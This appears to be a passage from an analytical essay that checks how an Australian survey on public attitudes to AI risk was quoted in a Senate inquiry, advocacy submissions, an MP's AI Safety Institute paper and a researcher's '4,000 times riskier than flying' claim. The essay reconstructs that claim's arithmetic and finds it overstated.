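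Noetel and colleagues wrote that nine in ten supported Australia leading international efforts on AI, but their longer summary gives eight in ten. Rounding probably doesn't explain the difference, because the summary rounds the 86% who want a regulator up to nine in ten, so eight in ten should mean less than 85%. The regulator and leadership results are next to each other in the summary, and somebody may have copied the wrong one. The summary also describes a broader question, about leading the "development and governance" of AI, which would include building it. The percentage in the technical report would show which figure is right. Until someone checks it, "about eight in ten" is safer to quote.

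Noetel and colleagues also wrote that Australians would prefer the government to put preventing dangerous outcomes ahead of "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone". The quoted phrase looks like another option from the list of government priorities, from which people could choose three. If so, they could choose both. More of them put prevention in their top three, but that doesn't mean they would give up the benefits to get it.

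The researchers supported only half of their claim that there is a gap between what worries the public and what "media and government" focus on. They compared the survey with the government's interim response, but gave no measure of media coverage.

### The Senate inquiry

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, less than three weeks after the article. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings, according to *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of its final report. One submission came from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that develops and advocates policies. The charity's summary of its case, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, referred to "overwhelming public concern about the risks of AI" and listed a representative survey of Australian adults, evidently SARA, among its key resources.

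"Overwhelming" fits the 80% who agreed with the extinction statement, but not the same survey's finding that more people supported the development of AI than opposed it. The charity mainly asked for an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced systems, drive research and work with similar bodies abroad. In their articles and summary, the SARA team reported support for a regulator, audits and a pause, but gave no result on an institute.

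The committee cites the survey once, second-hand, in its chapter on regulation, published that November. It wrote that Good Ancestors had pointed to "a University of Queensland survey" showing strong public interest in auditing AI systems, with mandatory audits before release the second most selected priority. This fits the survey team's summary, in which the team lists audits first among the popular options after preventing catastrophe, but reports only that at least one in four people chose each of those options. The Senate report gives the rank but not the percentage, the year or the sample size, so readers could easily assume that a majority chose audits.

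Three paragraphs after citing the survey, on the same page, the committee noted that several participants wanted a body to oversee AI, such as a safety institute. Its footnote lists Ready Research, which helped to run the survey, among them. Because the committee credited the survey only to the university, readers could not tell that one of the organisations behind it was also asking for an oversight body.

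Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, gave evidence on 16 August 2024. He was also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, whose press release about the hearing, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, repeated the claim that 80% of Australians "think AI risk is a global priority". It added that "most respondents" said the government's focus should be preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes.

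That second claim goes further than the team's summary, which gives no percentage for the top option. Each respondent picked three priorities, so the percentages for all the options add up to 300. If there were ten options, for example, an even spread would give each one 30%, and an option could come first with 40%, less than a majority. "The most commonly chosen priority" would have been accurate.

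### What the senators did with it

The committee recommended a dedicated AI law for high-risk uses that would also cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. This resembled what SARA's respondents wanted, but the committee gave other reasons and did not mention the survey when stating its own views. It wanted a single law because it feared that piecemeal changes would leave gaps, and because other countries were moving in the same direction. It wanted to include general-purpose models because of the companies' secrecy, market power and use of copyrighted and personal material, and because Amazon, Google and Meta had avoided its questions. The "broad support" it described for regulating according to risk came from people and organisations that took part in the inquiry.

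Sadler's testimony had the clearest influence on a senator. Pocock (2024), an independent, recommended in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* that the government fund a national AI safety centre in its next budget. He quoted Sadler's argument that the existing National AI Centre promotes AI adoption and so has a competing interest on safety. Pocock cited no survey, and the argument does not depend on how many Australians worry about AI.

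The committee was also divided. In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted safeguards that would not limit the opportunities AI offers. Any later official use of SARA would most likely appear in the government's April 2026 response to the inquiry, or in submissions to parliament's 2026 Joint Select Committee.

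### The guardrails consultation and the 2025 election

In September 2024, while the inquiry was still running, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, in areas such as testing, transparency and accountability. It asked whether to add them to existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law and amend existing laws, or create a new AI Act for the whole economy.

In its account of its submission, *Mandatory Guardrails*, Good Ancestors supported the general direction but argued that one set of rules for every model, developer and user would regulate some too much and others too little. It compared European and Canadian definitions of high-risk AI. The account mentions no survey, and SARA would probably not have helped, because the choice of law is separate from the choice of who enforces it. Someone who wants a regulator like the one for medicines could consistently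 favour any of the three legal options.

Before the 2025 federal election, Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties with an accompanying release, which Journal of Cyber Policy reposted as *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The release quoted Alexander Saeri, one of SARA's researchers, as saying that Australians had wanted stronger safeguards "since at least 2020". The "new research" he was commenting on appears to have been a different survey, so statistics that appear beside his name do not necessarily come from SARA.

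### Kate Chaney's paper

The doubtful nine-in-ten figure reached federal politics in November 2025, when Kate Chaney, the independent member of parliament for Curtin in Western Australia, used it twice in *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (Chaney, 2025). It appeared once in a row of large statistics and once to show wide support for working with other countries on AI. Chaney did not give the survey's name or year, but she linked the figure to the University of Queensland's magazine version of the 2024 article. The survey answers were by then 21 months old. She repeated the article's number correctly, so if it is wrong, the researchers made the error.

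She paired it with the Minderoo Foundation's finding that 81% supported a stronger government role in overseeing AI. She left out the 59% in the same survey who preferred heavy regulation when they were also offered an opposing view.

SARA's better-known results would have been awkward for Chaney. Respondents overwhelmingly supported a new regulator, but she insisted that the institute should have no regulatory powers and should lend its expertise to existing regulators. Respondents also put catastrophe first, while she wanted the institute to monitor harms that are already happening, such as chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts, as well as the catastrophic scenarios that overseas institutes tend to concentrate on. The survey supports only a small part of her proposal, though that does not make the proposal a bad one.

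### The argument with the Productivity Commission

In his January 2026 article, Noetel argued against the Productivity Commission's view that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". He said the Commission feared that badly designed rules would slow innovation and waste productivity gains, and preferred to rely on existing privacy, consumer protection and discrimination laws. The Australian Institute of Company Directors told the Senate inquiry that the Commission had also advised against rules that were stricter than those overseas or inconsistent with them.

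People outside the technology industry share parts of this position. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the senators that discrimination law already covers new technology. She wanted the government to adapt existing laws where it could and then look for gaps. If the law already forbids employers from rejecting people because of their race, a second law against doing so with software may add paperwork but little protection.

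But the government had found gaps in existing law. According to its guardrails paper, many laws assume that a human makes the decision, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system does. People harmed by AI may also struggle to get redress if they can't find out how the system works. Noetel added that consumer law does not deal with autonomous systems that pursue goals. Treating AI-specific rules as a "last resort" still allows them where existing law fails, so much of the disagreement is about whether it fails here. A survey can't help to answer that, but lawyers and engineers can.

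When SARA 2025 asked respondents what stops people using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. Noetel concluded that over-regulation is not a barrier to adoption, but these answers don't show that. If rules hold back adoption, they do so mainly by leading companies to delay products or never build them. Customers don't see this, so few would name regulation as their reason for not using a chatbot. The concern about privacy also fits the Commission's position, because privacy law is one of the existing frameworks it wants to use.

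Nine in ten respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust in AI. Greater trust would plausibly lead to greater use of AI, but people can give this answer without changing their behaviour. Adoption rates before and after similar rules took effect abroad would be better evidence.

Noetel's foreign examples are a more direct answer to the Commission. The European Union has a law specific to AI, and California regulates the most advanced models. Australia would hardly be unusual internationally if it adopted similar rules.

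### Where "4,000 times" comes from

The title of Noetel's article comes from his claim that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of commercial aviation. He added that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. The survey's 933 respondents said how safe AI should be compared with flying, but they did not supply either number. Noetel combined their answers with other people's forecasts of a catastrophe, which he gave as 2% to 12% by 2100. For aviation, he used about 150 deaths a year, or a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight.

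He did not show the calculation in the article. The most obvious way to reproduce it is to spread a 2% risk evenly over 75 years, which gives 0.02 ÷ 75, or 1 in 3,750 a year. That is 8,000 times the 1 in 30 million risk per flight, twice his figure. The ratio also means little, because it compares a risk per year with a risk per flight.

Noetel's comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day suggests another method. Four thousand times 150 deaths a year is 600,000, or about 1,640 a day, which is roughly the number of people five Dreamliners would hold at 330 each. (He also wrote "1 every 4 hours", which would be six a day.) So he seems to have compared expected deaths, multiplying the number of people a catastrophe would kill by its probability and spreading the result over the years. This has the advantage of using deaths per year on both sides.

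The answer then depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. To get 600,000 expected deaths a year from a 2% risk over 75 years, a catastrophe would have to kill an average of 600,000 × 75 ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's 8 billion. A mixture of outcomes could produce roughly that average, such as a 0.4% chance of extinction and a 1.6% chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

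| Deaths in a catastrophe, at a 2% risk by 2100 | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity | About 213,000 | About 1,400 |
| 2.25 billion people | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| Everyone | About 2.1 million | About 14,000 |

The higher figure fits the same method. Thirty thousand times 150 is 4.5 million deaths a year. A 12% risk would produce that number if the average catastrophe killed 2.8 billion people. This makes the reconstruction more likely to be right, but only the researchers' calculations could confirm it.

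"At least 4,000" is therefore too strong, since a 2% risk of losing a tenth of humanity would be 1,400 times the risk of flying. That would still fall far short of the level of safety respondents asked for, so the exact multiple matters less than the 2% estimate. Someone who thought the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 1 in 100,000 would expect about 107 deaths a year, fewer than aviation causes.

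Forecasters also disagree about what counts as AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some participants could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate from AI and attributed a smaller share of the risk to it.

Another problem is that Noetel wrote that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the forecasts cover the rest of the century. If most of the danger comes from systems not yet built, the risk this year is below the yearly average for the century. A shorter forecast would suit his claim better. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the judgements of more than 270 experts, includes estimates of catastrophic risk for 2025 to 2030.

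The picture of daily plane crashes also misleads by suggesting a steady loss of life that anyone could observe. A 2% forecast means a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens and a small chance of an enormous one. Multiplying deaths by probability is a reasonable way to compare the two, and some people would give the catastrophe even more weight because humanity might never recover. But the AI figure is a judgement about something that has never happened, whereas aviation's 150 deaths were counted. Nobody knows whether the gap is 4,000 times bigger than the public thinks, as claimed in the article's title, because nobody asked people how big they thought it was.

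### How the claim changed in retelling

The University of Queensland repeated both multiples in its notice the next day, also without the calculation. Academic Jobs, a careers website, then gave them a new meaning. Its article *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought* presents the gap alongside failure rates of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for each use of an AI system, compared with 1 in 100 million for aviation. Those rates would make AI 10,000 to 100,000 times riskier, so they can't be the source of the 4,000 figure. They also describe how often a system fails in ordinary use, which tells us little about the probability of a global catastrophe. The website also says SARA's surveys began in 2020, four years before the first one took place.

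It also states that the government funded its AI Safety Institute "in response to calls like SARA's". It gives no evidence for this, and there are other explanations. In May 2024 Australia had joined an international commitment to create or expand such institutes. By Chaney's count in November 2025, Australia and Kenya were the only members of the international network that still lacked one. Microsoft had told the Senate inquiry that Australia had an opportunity to join in. The government announced the institute later that November, and the SARA 2025 technical report is dated after the announcement. The 2024 results were available in time and may have helped advocates make their case, but showing that they affected the decision would require evidence such as a ministerial briefing that relied on them.
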